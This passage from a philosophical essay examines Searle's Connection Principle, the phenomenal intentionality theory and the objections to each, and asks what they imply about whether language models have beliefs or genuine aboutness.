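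The claim that only living things can think or refer needs its own argument. The article says that a genuine agent pursues goals to promote things it cares about, and that caring builds up from signals that regulate warmth and nutrition. That may well be how caring arose in animals, but it doesn't show that caring can't arise in other ways. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2026) instead asks whether language models have internal representations and dispositions to act, and argues that they meet key conditions from several theories of representation. Those theories are attempts to explain what makes a state about something without first asking who gave the system its goals.

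## Searle's argument that aspectual shape requires consciousness

Searle thinks only consciousness can explain why a mental state presents its object in one way and not another. In "Consciousness, Explanatory Inversion, and Cognitive Science" (1990), and again in *The Rediscovery of the Mind*, he argued that every unconscious intentional state must be accessible in principle to consciousness, a claim he calls the Connection Principle.

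Searle was attacking the common practice in cognitive science of attributing to people representations that they cannot bring to mind in the way they can recall a memory of their childhood home. Dennett gives the examples of Noam Chomsky, who holds that something in a speaker's brain represents principles of grammar, and David Marr, who held that the visual system produces an early sketch of the objects in view. If Searle is right, these representations are not really about anything.

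Searle starts by comparing his belief that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, which he seldom thinks about, with the fatty coating on his nerve fibres, called myelin. Neither is conscious, and both may be essential to his mental life. Yet only the belief is mental, so something other than present consciousness must make it mental.

### The six steps

The 1990 version of the argument runs as follows:

1. Original aboutness differs from as-if aboutness, and only original aboutness is mental. Otherwise even water running downhill would be mental, since we can describe it as trying to reach the bottom.
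2. Every state with original aboutness has an aspectual shape, whether or not it is conscious. Believing that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris is different from believing that the tallest iron structure built in France before 1900 is in the French capital.
3. No description of behaviour or of neurons completely captures an aspectual shape. Everything a person does to get water is also a way of getting H2O, and a description of firing neurons mentions neither.
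4. While a mental state is unconscious, it consists entirely of neural states and processes. A man in dreamless sleep still believes that Denver is the capital of Colorado. Searle asks what fact about the man makes this true, and finds nothing there except neurons and what they are doing.
5. So an unconscious intentional state is one that could be a conscious thought or experience. The earlier steps seem to contradict each other, because the sleeper's belief has an aspect but consists only of things that have none. Searle sees one way out, which is that the belief has its aspect because it could be a conscious thought with that aspect.
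6. So what exists when someone has an unconscious intentional state is a feature of the brain that can cause conscious thoughts. We call a liquid bleach while it is still in the bottle because of what it can do, and we say that the sleeper believes something for the same sort of reason.

The book's version of the argument has seven steps, because Searle adds after the first that unconscious states have original aboutness. When we say that a man has a repressed hatred of his father, we mean it literally. If it were a figure of speech, it couldn't explain anything he does.

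Searle argues that an unconscious intentional state must be of a sort that can cause a conscious thought, even if repression or brain damage permanently prevents that thought from occurring. He calls states that meet this condition "shallow unconscious" and concludes that there are no "deep unconscious" intentional states.

### Water or H2O

Most of the dispute is about step 3. Suppose a thirsty man walks to the tap and drinks. Nothing in this behaviour makes it the case that he wants the liquid as water and not as H2O. Searle argues that asking him wouldn't necessarily settle the matter either. If the man says yes to "Do you want water?" and no to "Do you want H2O?", his answers settle it only if he means what we mean by those words, and his behaviour doesn't settle that. If we ask him to define them, we can raise the same doubt about the words in his definitions.

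Searle's claim is about what desires consist in, not how hard other people's desires are to discover. Behaviour can be excellent evidence of what someone wants, just as a high thermometer reading is excellent evidence of a fever. But a fever doesn't consist in the reading, and Searle thinks wanting water, as opposed to H2O, doesn't consist in any amount of behaviour.

The claim about neurons is less obvious, because Searle also believes that brain processes are enough to cause every mental state. He imagines a "brain-o-scope" that a scientist could use to tell that somebody wanted water but not H2O. The scientist would still have to infer the desire from a pattern of neural firing, using a law that connects the two, so a description of the neurons does not by itself describe the desire.

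That is hard to deny, but it is equally true of things that nobody finds puzzling. A list of the positions and velocities of all the molecules in a lake doesn't mention waves, yet the waves are just the molecules moving. Prata, in *O problema da forma aspectual na concepção de Searle sobre o inconsciente*, points out that Searle sometimes says that we can't completely characterise an aspect in neural terms, and sometimes that there are no aspects at the level of neurons. Only the second claim contradicts the idea that a sleeper's belief is both neural and aspectual, and it doesn't follow from the first.

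Searle's best argument for the second claim is his answer to an objection from Ned Block. Block asked why there couldn't be a zombie, a creature that is never conscious but has beliefs and desires. Searle asks us to imagine building a zombie that looks for water and programming it to say that it wants water but doesn't want any H2O. He then borrows Quine's argument about the word for rabbits to argue that there is no fact about what the zombie means by "water", because however much it said, some other interpretation would fit equally well. Searle infers that the zombie has no aspectual shapes, and therefore no aboutness. We do determinately mean water, and Searle thinks this presupposes consciousness.

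Kriegel (2003), in *Is Intentionality Dependent upon Consciousness?*, extends the argument to relations between the brain and its surroundings. Whatever causal links connect someone's neurons with rabbits also connect them with undetached rabbit parts, so the links don't seem to determine which of the two an unconscious belief is about. But Kriegel then asks what gives a conscious thought its definite aspect. If it is some subtle natural relation between the brain and rabbits, unconscious states might have that relation too. If it is not a natural relation, the mind is not wholly part of nature, and a committed naturalist will reject Searle's argument for that reason.

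Searle has no answer to Kriegel's question. Fodor and Lepore complain in *What Is The Connection Principle?* that he gives no reason why consciousness should make the difference, rather than the relative humidity or the time of day. This is a little unfair, because people can notice that consciously thinking of something as water is different from thinking of it as H2O, and they notice nothing of the kind about humidity. But this doesn't explain how conscious thoughts get their aspects, or show that nothing else could have them. Some later philosophers have tried to explain how experience fixes an aspect, while others hold that a thinker's inferences fix it without experience.

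### Whether the argument assumes its conclusion

Van Gulick (1995), in *Why the connection argument doesn't work*, objects that Searle's notion of aspectual shape tacitly assumes consciousness. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phenomenal Intentionality* (2016), Van Gulick thinks that, on a less contentious notion, Searle fails to show that only consciousness could account for aspects.

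Step 2 may already assume that the agent is conscious. Searle says that an aspect must matter to the agent, and that a man can want water without wanting H2O "from the agent's point of view". If only conscious beings have points of view, step 2 comes close to assuming the conclusion, and someone who doubts the conclusion has no reason to accept the step. Searle may instead mean only that the man's state represents the liquid in one way and not another, and that this affects what he thinks and does. Step 2 is then plausible, but it is no longer clear that facts about his brain and behaviour leave anything out. Barz (2007), in *Is there a conceptual connection between intentionality and consciousness?*, similarly distinguishes two readings of "aspectual shape" and two of "irreducibly subjective", and concludes that every version of the argument has at least one false premise.

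Dennett suggests that Searle's "aspectual shape" is what other theorists would call the description under which someone consciously appreciates a thing. He sees no good reason to rule out unconscious descriptions. Searle would presumably reply that an unconscious description is just more symbols, which need interpreting as much as the zombie's words do. The dispute then returns to whether anything other than consciousness can settle an interpretation.

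According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Martin Davies argued that Searle may be right about one kind of aboutness, but that cognitive scientists also use other kinds that don't depend on consciousness. An example from Kriegel shows what such a kind might be like. When a fish detects an approaching whale, the resulting state of its nervous system makes it flee. There may be no fact about whether this state represents a whale or undetached parts of a whale, but it still carries information about what is coming, and that information explains why the fish swims away.

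Searle would call this as-if aboutness. But unlike water running downhill, the fish can do something that looks very much like making a mistake, such as fleeing from the shadow of a boat. A linguist may be content to say that rules of grammar are in the brain in the same sense as the information about the whale. Searle could then keep the word "intentional" for states with fully definite aspects, and most of the linguist's explanations would still hold.

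### What "accessible in principle" means

Searle himself raised an apparent counterexample to the principle. Suppose neuroscientists find a brain configuration that people have when, and only when, they want water. They then discover a group of people who have this configuration and go looking for water, but can never become conscious of wanting it. The cause is how their brains are built, not illness or injury. These people seem to have a desire that is inaccessible to consciousness even in principle.

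Searle denies that the unusual group, who have the brain configuration but never consciously want water, have a desire that could not in principle become conscious. He argues that the scientists were entitled to call the configuration a desire for water only because it can cause a conscious desire for water. In the unusual group, something must be blocking this effect, but the configuration still has the power to produce it.

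Block replied by imagining a different group. In one dialect of English, people pronounce a hard *g* in "finger" but not in "singer". They haven't just memorised a list of words, because if you tell them that "to bling" is to look under tables, they will pronounce "blinger" like "singer". A linguist might explain this by supposing that they unconsciously apply a rule, which is the sort of explanation Searle rejects. Now imagine people who are conscious of applying the rule, and suppose that whenever they apply it they are in the same brain state as ordinary speakers of the dialect. By Searle's reasoning, the ordinary speakers' brain state also has the power to cause a conscious thought of the rule, but something is blocking it. We could tell the same story about any unconscious process in cognitive science, so the principle would no longer exclude any of them.

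Searle might answer that there are people who consciously want water, whereas Block's people are imaginary. But then whether a brain state counts as a desire would depend on whether certain other people exist, which is hard to believe.

Kriegel tries to make "in principle" more precise by proposing that a state is potentially conscious if it could be conscious without any change in the laws of psychology. Requiring only that the state be conscious in some conceivable world would be too weak, since even an amoeba might be conscious in that sense. Kriegel's definition would exclude Block's rule of pronunciation if a psychological law keeps it out of awareness. But Searle also wants to count as real the desire of people who can't become conscious of wanting water, so he would have to explain why no such law applies to them.

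Block also asked which kind of consciousness Searle meant. If he meant access consciousness, two brain states could be exactly alike in themselves, yet only one would be mental, because only that one was placed where it could be used in reasoning and speech. If he meant phenomenal consciousness, he would have to show that there is nothing it is like to apply the pronunciation rule. Perhaps one part of the brain has experiences that are not available to the parts controlling speech.

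Searle replied that by "consciousness" he meant the awareness that begins when someone wakes and lasts until they fall into dreamless sleep, and that he recognised no access sense of the word. Block had mentioned drivers who arrive at the office remembering nothing of the journey. Searle thought they had been aware of the road at the edge of their attention, since otherwise they would have crashed. His reply clarifies which kind of consciousness he meant, but it doesn't rule out Block's hidden experiences.

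### A word on the tip of the tongue

Fodor and Lepore think a good formulation of the principle must be both plausible and "tendentious", by which they mean that it conflicts with something cognitive scientists actually say. They argue that Searle has no version that is both.

One version of Searle's claim is that a creature that could never be conscious couldn't have beliefs and desires. Fodor and Lepore find this plausible, and cognitive scientists can accept it because the unconscious states they describe belong to creatures that are conscious at least some of the time. Another version is that we can conceive of any unconscious state being conscious. Nobody needs to deny this either. If a pill let people observe their own processing of grammar, linguists' theories of that processing could still be true.

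A third version of Searle's claim is that for every unconscious state, some other state with the same content could be conscious. Unconscious rules of grammar meet this condition, because a linguist who writes about a rule has conscious thoughts with the same content as a speaker's unconscious representation of it. To challenge linguists' appeal to such rules, Searle has to claim that the *very same* state that is unconscious in the speaker could have been conscious.

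Fodor and Lepore see no reason to believe that. Their example is having a word on the tip of your tongue. People in this state guess the word's first letter and number of syllables much better than chance. One explanation is that each word a person knows has a unit in memory with a variable level of activation. When the level is high but below a threshold, the unit influences the person's guesses. When it crosses the threshold, the word comes to mind, and the unit has very different effects on what the person says and does.

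A mental state's effects are part of what makes it the kind of state it is. Someone's doubt that it will rain could not have been a belief that it will rain, because a state with the effects of a belief would have been a different state. If becoming conscious changes a state's effects as much as the example suggests, then perhaps no state of almost remembering a word could have been a conscious memory of it. Fodor and Lepore compare a whisper and a shout, which can have the same content even though a particular whisper probably could not have been a shout.

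They don't claim to know whether this is true of words on the tip of the tongue, and they admit that their objection is technical. But they argue that Searle has to rule out every such case.

Searle replied in 1994 that there is nothing mysterious about "in principle". González-Castán (1999) quotes the reply in *The Connection Principle and the Classificatory Scheme of Reality*. Searle said that calling a substance poison means its structure enables it to poison somebody, even if it is not poisoning anybody now. Similarly, he said, talk of unconscious mental states is "talk of the causal powers of the system". He also denied that "conscious mental states" and "unconscious mental states" name two types of object in the head.

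This is a good answer to the objection about identity. A brain state can cause a conscious thought without turning into one, just as a poison can cause an illness without turning into one. The principle would still conflict with Chomsky's view, at least on a natural reading, because a linguist's conscious thought about a rule comes from studying linguistics, not from whatever in the brain applies the rule when the linguist speaks. But if an unconscious belief is only a power to cause conscious thoughts, it is no longer clear how the belief can have an aspect of its own.

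### Does a sleeping person's belief have an aspect?

By step 4, the sleeper's belief is only neural activity. If the belief has an aspectual shape during sleep, then some neural states have aspectual shapes, which Searle denies. If it doesn't, then by step 2 the belief isn't an intentional state.

González-Castán explains the second possibility by comparing two kinds of adjective. "Red" describes a kind of T-shirt, whereas a false diamond is not a diamond at all. Searle writes as if "unconscious" worked like "red", so that unconscious beliefs are one kind of belief. But if an unconscious belief is only a neural structure that can produce a conscious one, "unconscious" seems to work like "false", because a structure can produce a belief without being one, just as a seed can produce a tree without being a tree.

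Searle's best reply is that some words describe things by their powers. Poison is poisonous even in the bottle, and perhaps having a belief is also having a power of the right kind. In Kriegel's reconstruction, a conscious thought has its aspect in its own right, while an unconscious belief gets its aspect from the thought it would be if it were conscious. The sleeper's belief would then be about Denver as Denver because he would think of the city that way if the belief became conscious. This view is consistent, but it weakens step 2 because "having an aspect" now means something different for unconscious states. Schröder, in *Token-identity, consciousness, and the connection principle*, argues that being potentially conscious doesn't preserve an aspect the way being actually conscious does.

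Prata's objection is harder to meet. Searle wants unconscious states to explain behaviour. Suppose the man with the repressed hatred is rude to his father at dinner but would be polite to him at a masked ball, where he wouldn't recognise him. He hates him under the aspect of being his father, and that aspect affects how he behaves at dinner, while the hatred is still unconscious. A conscious thought that he might have had but didn't can't have made him rude. So the aspect must already be present in whatever causes his rudeness, and by step 4 that cause is entirely neural.

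Ludwig (1993), in *A Dilemma for Searle's Argument for the Connection Principle*, locates the problem in the move from step 4 to step 5, where Searle needs the claim that the neural facts about a sleeper are not sufficient for his belief to have an aspect. If this means only that the neural facts don't logically imply the aspect, they might still cause it, as Searle thinks they do when the man is awake, and then there is no need to bring in conscious thoughts. Suppose instead it means that the neural facts don't even cause the aspect. If that is because neural facts never cause aspects, Searle contradicts his own view that brains cause conscious thoughts. If it is true only of unconscious states, he has assumed what he set out to prove.

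Searle had already responded to objections like this one. He said that specifying a state's neural features does not yet specify its aspect, and that no aspect is "manifest" while the state is completely unconscious. Ludwig accepts the first point but denies that the second follows from it. The second point would also be trivial if "manifest" simply meant "conscious".

Ludwig nevertheless believes the Connection Principle. He thinks Searle should have asked what makes an unconscious state belong to one person and not another, though he doesn't develop that argument. Searle described his argument as "explanatory though not demonstrative", which seems the fairest reading. On that reading, Searle is challenging others to find something other than a link with consciousness that could give an unconscious state its aspectual shape, and the strength of his argument depends on how plausible the alternatives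 are.

### What follows if the principle is true

If Searle is right, many explanations in psychology would need rewriting. He accepts that the brain goes through intermediate stages to reach a judgment of distance, for example, but he thinks those stages have no mental content. Psychologists could describe what the neurons do and what useful result this has, but they could say that the visual system *infers* distance only as a figure of speech.

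One of the two claims Kriegel finds in Searle's statement of his view is that only a being that could have conscious intentional states can have any intentional states. If this is right, a language model that could never be conscious would have no beliefs of its own, however sensible its answers, although its sentences could still have derived meaning.

The other claim is that each unconscious intentional state must itself be potentially conscious. So even if a model had some experiences, some of the representations engineers find inside it might still lack original aboutness. For example, a pattern of activity that occurs whenever the text is in French would be about French, in Searle's sense, only if it could cause a conscious thought of French under that aspect. But a conscious model might keep its beliefs while nobody was running it, because its stored weights could have the power to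 produce conscious thoughts, as a sleeping person's brain does.

The principle does not help determine whether a machine is conscious. Searle imagines doctors gradually replacing a failing brain with silicon chips. In one case, the patient's experiences continue unchanged, which Searle considers empirically absurd but logically possible. In another, the experiences shrink to nothing while the body behaves normally. While going blind, the patient hears their own voice report a red object in front of them. Dennett points out that the doctors could never tell these two cases apart.

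If Searle is right, anyone who doesn't know whether a system is conscious also doesn't know whether it has beliefs. As with Dennett's spider, engineers could trace every calculation that led a language model to output "Hesperus is bright tonight" without learning whether any of the model's states were about Venus.

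## Phenomenal intentionality: aboutness grounded in experience

Searle held that consciousness gives mental states their aspects, but he never explained how a conscious thought gets its own. Supporters of the phenomenal intentionality theory answer that what an experience is like for the person having it is enough to make it about something. Ava, for example, is looking at a ripe tomato. On this theory, anyone who had exactly her experience would represent something red and round, whatever their brain was connected to and whether or not anyone interpreted them.

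Horgan and Tienson (2002) proposed the theory in opposition to a view they call separatism. Separatists think that pains and colour sensations have a feel but aren't about anything, that beliefs and desires are about things but have no feel, and that neither feature explains the other. Representationalists also reject separatism, but unlike Horgan and Tienson, they use aboutness to explain feel. For them, an experience of red is a representation of red that meets some further conditions.

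The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes three theses:

- **Strong.** All intentional states consist in experience. David Pitt, Katalin Farkas and Angela Mendelovici have defended versions of this.
- **Moderate.** Some intentional states consist in experience, and all the others get their aboutness at least partly from those. Searle, Kriegel, Horgan and Tienson, Brian Loar and Adam Pautz hold this or something close to it.
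- **Weak.** Some intentional states consist in experience. Charles Siewert and David Chalmers accept this, and so do representationalists.

Most supporters of the general approach hold the moderate thesis. The weak thesis allows for beliefs that are not grounded in experience at all, so someone can accept it and still think that an unconscious machine has beliefs.

### The argument from duplicates

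Imagine a creature whose experience is exactly like yours from the beginning of its life to the end. You know nothing else about it, and it may be a brain in a vat that a computer feeds with signals. Horgan and Tienson's argument, slightly simplified, is this:

1. Your duplicate's perceptual experiences present the same things as yours.
2. So your duplicate has the same perceptual beliefs as you.
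3. So your duplicate shares many of your other beliefs.
4. So experience alone fixes a great deal of what you perceive and believe.

Suppose you seem to see a picture hanging crooked, and your duplicate has the same experience. Each experience is accurate only if there is a crooked picture in front of whoever has it. You might check the picture with a spirit level, or find that your hand passes through it because it is a hologram, and your duplicate could seem to do the same things with the same results. Your duplicate also has the experience of accepting what it seems to see, and Horgan and Tienson think this is enough for belief. They extend the point to wondering whether to cook meatloaf and hoping that one's spouse isn't angry, since there is something it is like to do these things too.

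An obvious objection is that content depends on surroundings. If Alfred and Bertrand look at different barns and each says "That's an old barn", one may be right and the other wrong. Horgan and Tienson agree that the two statements have different truth conditions in this sense, but argue that they share truth conditions in another: there must be a real barn in front of the speaker, not a stage set, and it must be old. Experience fixes only these shared conditions. A brain in a vat can therefore have thoughts that purport to be about a person called Bill Clinton, but they don't refer to anyone, because the brain has never had the right connection with such a person.

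Bailey and Richards (2013), in *Horgan and Tienson on phenomenology and intentionality*, raise a more damaging objection. Even if sameness of experience guarantees sameness of content, it doesn't follow that a creature without the experience lacks the content. Your zombie twin has no experiences, so it isn't your experiential duplicate, and for all the argument shows, it could have every thought you have. Horgan and Tienson could try to answer this by showing that content changes whenever experience does. But then the two would always vary together, and a representationalist could say just as plausibly that content determines experience.

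*Phenomenology and Perceptual Content* (2019) adds that Horgan and Tienson's critics need a clearer account of which kind of content experience is supposed to fix. In any case, the argument supports at most the weak thesis and doesn't show that anything gets its aboutness *only* from experience.

### Is anything else enough for aboutness?

A second argument compares experience with the ingredients that other theories use:

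1. An inner state's tracking something, or playing a certain part in a system's workings, is not enough to make the state about anything.
2. Experience is enough, since nobody could have a reddish experience without representing redness.
3. So of the proposed sources of aboutness, only experience can do the job.
4. So all original aboutness comes from experience.

Woodward calls the first premise the "Real Problem" for causal theories. A sunflower's growth tracks the sun, but this doesn't seem to give the sunflower anything to think about. Supporters say brain states are no different in this respect. If a state in Ava's brain tracks Venus, we still have to explain how Venus becomes something she can notice she is thinking about or use in her reasoning.

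The first premise may only reflect a failure of imagination. People once found it just as hard to see how chemistry could be enough for life. Experience raises a similar puzzle, since nobody can explain why a certain pattern of firing neurons should feel like anything. Horgan and Tienson accept this, and say that the "hard problem" of consciousness therefore includes explaining why a physical state should be directed at one thing and not another. Combining the two puzzles may be progress, but the theory doesn't solve either of them.

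Piccinini, in *Recent Progress on Explaining Intentionality*, sees no separate problem about sufficiency, because whatever explains aboutness is automatically sufficient for it. Mendelovici replied, for herself and Bourget, that this is true but doesn't help, because we would still have to show that a proposed explanation accounts for the aboutness we notice in ourselves when we think that 2 + 2 = 4 or see a blue cup, and not for something else that shares a few of its features.

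The step from 3 to 4 is also open to question. Even if each rival ingredient fails by itself, some combination might succeed. Experience might also turn out to consist in tracking or functional role, and in that case the phenomenal intentionality theory and one of its supposed rivals would both be true.

### Rabbits, plus and quus

The third argument starts from how definite our thoughts are:

1. When you think that rabbits have tails, you are determinately thinking about rabbits, not about undetached rabbit parts.
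2. The facts about your brain, behaviour and surroundings don't settle which of these you are thinking about.
3. What it is like to think about rabbits differs from what it is like to think about undetached rabbit parts.
4. So experience settles what you are thinking about.

Kripke gave an arithmetical version of the puzzle in 1982. He defined a function called "quus":

- If *x* and *y* are both less than 57, then *x* quus *y* = *x* + *y*.
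- Otherwise, *x* quus *y* = 5.

20 plus 30 and 20 quus 30 are both 50, but 68 plus 57 is 125, while 68 quus 57 is 5. Suppose Ava has never added a number as large as 57. Every sum she has done fits both functions, so what makes it true that she has meant plus by "+" all along?

Ava's dispositions don't settle which function she means by "+". She would answer "125" if somebody asked her for 68 + 57, which rules out quus, but not a similar function that differs from addition only for numbers too long to read in a lifetime. She has no disposition to give either function's answer for those numbers, although addition has a correct one. She is also disposed to make mistakes, such as forgetting to carry a digit, and we don't conclude that she means some other function that makes those answers correct.

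Mendelovici and Bourget argue that the inferences among a thinker's symbols can't determine what the symbols stand for either. Suppose someone's brain contains a symbol V that stands for Venus, a symbol M that stands for Mars, and a symbol N that applies to planets closer to the Sun than the Earth is. "V is N" is true, and "M is N" is false. If we reinterpret the symbols by swapping the two planets, V stands for Mars, M stands for Venus, and N applies to Mars but not to Venus. "V is N" is still true, and "M is N" is still false. If we make the same swap for every other symbol, no sentence changes its truth value. We can also make the swap in only one possible world. Each sentence is still true in exactly the same worlds, so it entails what it did before, even though the symbols' meanings have changed.

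Someone might exclude the second interpretation as unnatural, since it would be odd for a symbol to stand for Venus in every possible world but one, where it stands for Mars. Mendelovici and Bourget reply that it isn't clear why naturalness should affect what a symbol means.

Another response is to add causal links to the planets themselves. They object that such links sometimes supply the wrong content. The brain state that represents red plausibly tracks a disposition to reflect light of around 650 nanometres, but the red we see is a vivid, warm quality that doesn't seem to involve wavelengths. They conclude that the disposition and the quality are different properties because their features differ. This argument is less convincing than the one about exchanging planets, since the vividness might belong to our experience of the colour and not to the colour.

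Premise 3 also faces a difficulty. Kripke considered and rejected the idea that meaning plus is a special kind of experience. If Ava got a distinctive headache whenever she thought of the "+" sign, she couldn't tell from the headache whether to answer "125" or "5". Horgan and Tienson would say that thinking of addition isn't like having a headache, because the experience already has addition as its content. That may be so, but it doesn't explain how an experience lasting a second or two could have addition as its content rather than any function that differs from addition at some enormous number.

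The argument may also commit its proponents to dualism, the view that consciousness is not physical. If premise 2 means that all the physical facts together leave open what Ava is thinking about, and experience settles it, then the physical facts don't fix her experience. Pautz supports the moderate thesis, but in *Does Phenomenology Ground Mental Content?* he objects to the argument for reasons of this kind.

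A physicalist could weaken premise 2. Perhaps a Martian who knew every physical fact about us couldn't *work out* that we think about rabbits, but the physical facts still fix our experience, and our experience fixes the content. This avoids dualism, but a functionalist can now give the same reply. Perhaps the functional facts fix the content directly, even though the Martian couldn't work that out either. So the argument either requires dualism or gives experience no clear advantage over rival explanations of content.

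### Does thinking have a feel of its own?

The determinacy argument requires thoughts to have their own feel, which philosophers call cognitive phenomenology. The duplicates argument also relies on cognitive phenomenology for beliefs that go beyond perception. Philosophers agree that thinking often comes with mental images, inner speech and emotions, but they dispute whether it has any feel beyond these, and whether that feel differs from one thought to the next.

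Most of the evidence consists of pairs of experiences that seem to differ only in understanding. Galen Strawson compares a person who speaks only French with one who speaks only English as both listen to the news in French. They hear the same sounds but have very different experiences. Horgan and Tienson ask readers to take "Visiting relatives can be boring" first as a remark about relatives who visit and then as one about going to see relatives. Another of their examples is "Dogs dogs dog dog dogs", which sounds like nonsense until one realises that "dog" can be a verb and that the sentence has the same structure as "Cats dogs chase catch mice."

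Sceptics agree that these experiences differ but think images and feelings account for the difference. Someone who reads the sentence about relatives one way may picture an aunt on the doorstep, while someone who reads it the other way may picture a long train journey. Mendelovici describes a case designed to rule out this explanation. A chiliagon has a thousand sides and a megagon has a million, so both look like circles. Suppose someone who wrongly calls chiliagons "megagons" looks at a chiliagon, while you look at a megagon. You both have much the same image and the same word in mind, but you are thinking of different shapes. If your experiences differ, the difference must come from the thoughts. It is harder to say whether the experiences do differ, and people who introspect give conflicting reports.

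Bailey and Richards argue that images can't fix what a thought is about. One person may picture a plate of meatloaf while believing that dinner tonight is meatloaf, and another may have the same image while thinking that soy-loaf is a healthy alternative. The philosopher Robert Wilson doubts that the same thought always feels the same. He reports that he imagined sounds and pictures from a television speech when he thought that George Bush was President, but that after a break he had the same thought without any such sounds or pictures.

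Mendelovici and Bourget take a middle position. They think that when we think about birds or monkeys, only the gist of the idea is present in consciousness. For example, a philosopher may say in conversation that mental properties "supervene" on physical ones without having a definition of the word in mind. If asked what it means, the philosopher may explain that any two possible worlds with the same physical properties have the same mental properties. Mendelovici and Bourget suggest that this definition is connected with the original remark only because the philosopher is disposed to accept it as what they meant.

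This is a believable description of ordinary thinking, but it weakens the determinacy argument. If the experience of thinking about addition contains only the gist of addition, it probably doesn't distinguish plus from quus. The speaker's disposition to give a definition might distinguish them, but the argument was supposed to show that dispositions aren't enough. Mendelovici and Bourget would answer that each definition can itself be the content of a conscious thought, which would require some conscious thoughts to be much more precise than the gist.

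### How unconscious states could have content

Piccinini calls the phenomenal intentionality theory a nonstarter because much aboutness is unconscious. Ava's belief during dreamless sleep is one example, and the early stages of visual processing seem to be another. Piccinini proposes to explain unconscious aboutness first and bring in consciousness only where it is needed.

Mendelovici and Bourget, who accept the strong thesis, reply that neither Ava's belief while she is asleep nor states in early vision are genuinely about anything. While asleep, Ava is disposed to think that Hesperus is a bright object in the sky, but being disposed to think something is different from thinking it. They agree that states in early vision track edges and affect later processing, and that scientists may usefully call them representations, but deny that this is the aboutness we find in conscious thought.

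Pitt and Bourget have separately suggested that some unconscious states may be experiences that we don't notice. A person with blindsight, for instance, might experience a line in the blind area without being able to report the experience. But it is hard to believe that every stage of grammatical processing has its own hidden experience.

The moderate thesis lets unconscious states have real but derived content. Its supporters have proposed several ways in which this could happen.

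Searle thought that an unconscious belief gets its content from the conscious thought it can cause. Christopher Peacocke objected that being able to cause a conscious thought isn't enough for belief. A man might think that women are as capable as men whenever he considers the matter, yet never promote a woman or take a woman's advice. Most people would say that he has an unconscious sexist belief, even though he consciously thinks the opposite.

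Loar, like Horgan and Tienson, holds that a state can get its content from its functional place in a network that includes experiences. Ava's standing belief about Hesperus, for example, affects where she looks after sunset, what she expects to see there, and what she thinks when she sees it. This version accounts better for the sexist man, because his behaviour counts as well as his conscious thoughts.

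**An ideal interpreter.** Kriegel proposes that an unconscious state has a certain content if and only if an ideal interpreter would be disposed to ascribe that content to it. The interpreter is perfectly rational and knows everything about the world, including everyone's experiences, except the facts about derived content. The unconscious state then gets its content from the interpreter's conscious thoughts. The interpreter doesn't have to exist, since Mendelovici and Bourget define derived aboutness as coming from other instances of aboutness that are actual "or merely possible".

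### What follows for a machine without experience

Suppose a language model has no experiences but correctly answers questions about Venus and has internal states that vary with the topic. If the strong thesis is true, none of those states is about Venus. Giving the model a camera or a body wouldn't change this unless it also gave the model experiences. A conscious brain in a vat, by contrast, would have thoughts despite having no contact with the world. Mendelovici and Bourget could still accept that the model contains representations in cognitive scientists' sense of the word, so they needn't dispute an engineer's claim to have found a state that represents French.

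The case against machine thought is weaker than this suggests. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in its May 2026 revision, specifies that the theses concern all *actual* intentional states, and that supporters can accept that other possible kinds have nothing to do with consciousness. The strong thesis, if true, therefore applies to machines that already exist. But anyone who admits that aboutness without experience is possible needs a reason to think that no existing machine has it. In 1900 only humans could play chess, but that would have been a poor reason to deny that a later machine was playing it.

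Supporters therefore need a further premise, that aboutness is impossible without experience or at least that the machines in question lack aboutness. The duplicates argument can't support this premise, because it doesn't even show that a zombie lacks thoughts. The argument from sufficiency could support it, because if tracking and functional role can't make a brain state about anything, they can't make a computer state about anything either, although some other ingredient still might. The determinacy argument supports a weaker conclusion. It may show that an unconscious system couldn't represent rabbits *as opposed to* undetached rabbit parts, but the system could still have content that is indefinite between the two.

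The moderate versions differ on whether such a model has beliefs. On the dispositional version, as on Searle's Connection Principle, a model that could never be conscious has no beliefs. If beliefs instead require functional ties to experience, the answer depends on whose experience counts. The model has none of its own, but conscious people wrote the text it learned from and read its answers. A shopping list has such ties too, so a supporter would presumably require the experiences to belong to the believer. On Pautz's related view, experience helps determine what it is rational for someone to believe, which in turn determines what they do believe. A system with no experiences could not get content for its beliefs in this way.

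On Kriegel's version, however, the model might have beliefs. An ideal interpreter who knew everything about its processing and behaviour might ascribe to it the belief that Hesperus is a planet. If so, the model would have that belief, with derived content, even if it had never been conscious and never could be.

This result has two difficulties. First, an interpreter can use facts about a sleeping person's experiences to decide whether that person's belief is about rabbits or rabbit parts. An unconscious model has no experiences, so anyone who accepts premise 2 of the determinacy argument should expect many of its beliefs to remain indefinite, unless the interpreter may rely on what people mean by the same words. Second, a rational interpreter needs reasons for ascribing a belief, and these would be patterns in what the model does and how it works. If the patterns are good enough reasons,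 it is unclear what the experience of an interpreter who may not exist adds to them. Without that experience, the view is very close to Dennett's.

Even if a model were conscious, it might not understand its own words. Krzanowski argues for this in *Consciousness, normativity, and intrinsic meaning in large language models* with a thought experiment. Someone who can't read hieroglyphs could copy them carefully, fully conscious and with a clear goal, without meaning anything by them. A supporter of the phenomenal intentionality theory can accept this example, because the copyist's experience is still about the shapes on the page. But the example shows that a conscious model's experiences might be about something quite different from what its sentences mean.

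What a conscious AI's thoughts could be about depends partly on whether thinking has a feel of its own. Turner (2020), in *The Cognitive Phenomenology Argument for Disembodied AI Consciousness*, argues that if thought has a feel that doesn't depend on the senses, a conscious AI wouldn't need a body. It could then have an experience of thinking about Venus without ever having seen anything. If all experience is sensory, a conscious model would need sensation before its thoughts could have original intentionality, and we couldn't tell from its fluent English what it was sensing.

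## Aboutness without consciousness: information, function and inferential role

Searle challenged his opponents to find something other than consciousness that could give a mental state its aspect. Philosophers who want to explain aboutness in physical terms have appealed to the information a state carries, the function it has acquired through evolution or learning, or its role in reasoning. Any such account must allow for mistakes, as when Ava takes an aeroplane's light for Hesperus, and must explain how she can think of Venus as Hesperus without thinking of it as Phosphorus.

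### What a compass indicates

Smoke means fire, whether or not anyone sees it. Dretske wanted to explain the mind starting from this sort of meaning, which he called indicating, or carrying information. In *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, Dretske (1983) said that, roughly, a signal carries the information that something is the case if and only if the probability that it is the case is 1 given the signal and less than 1 without it.

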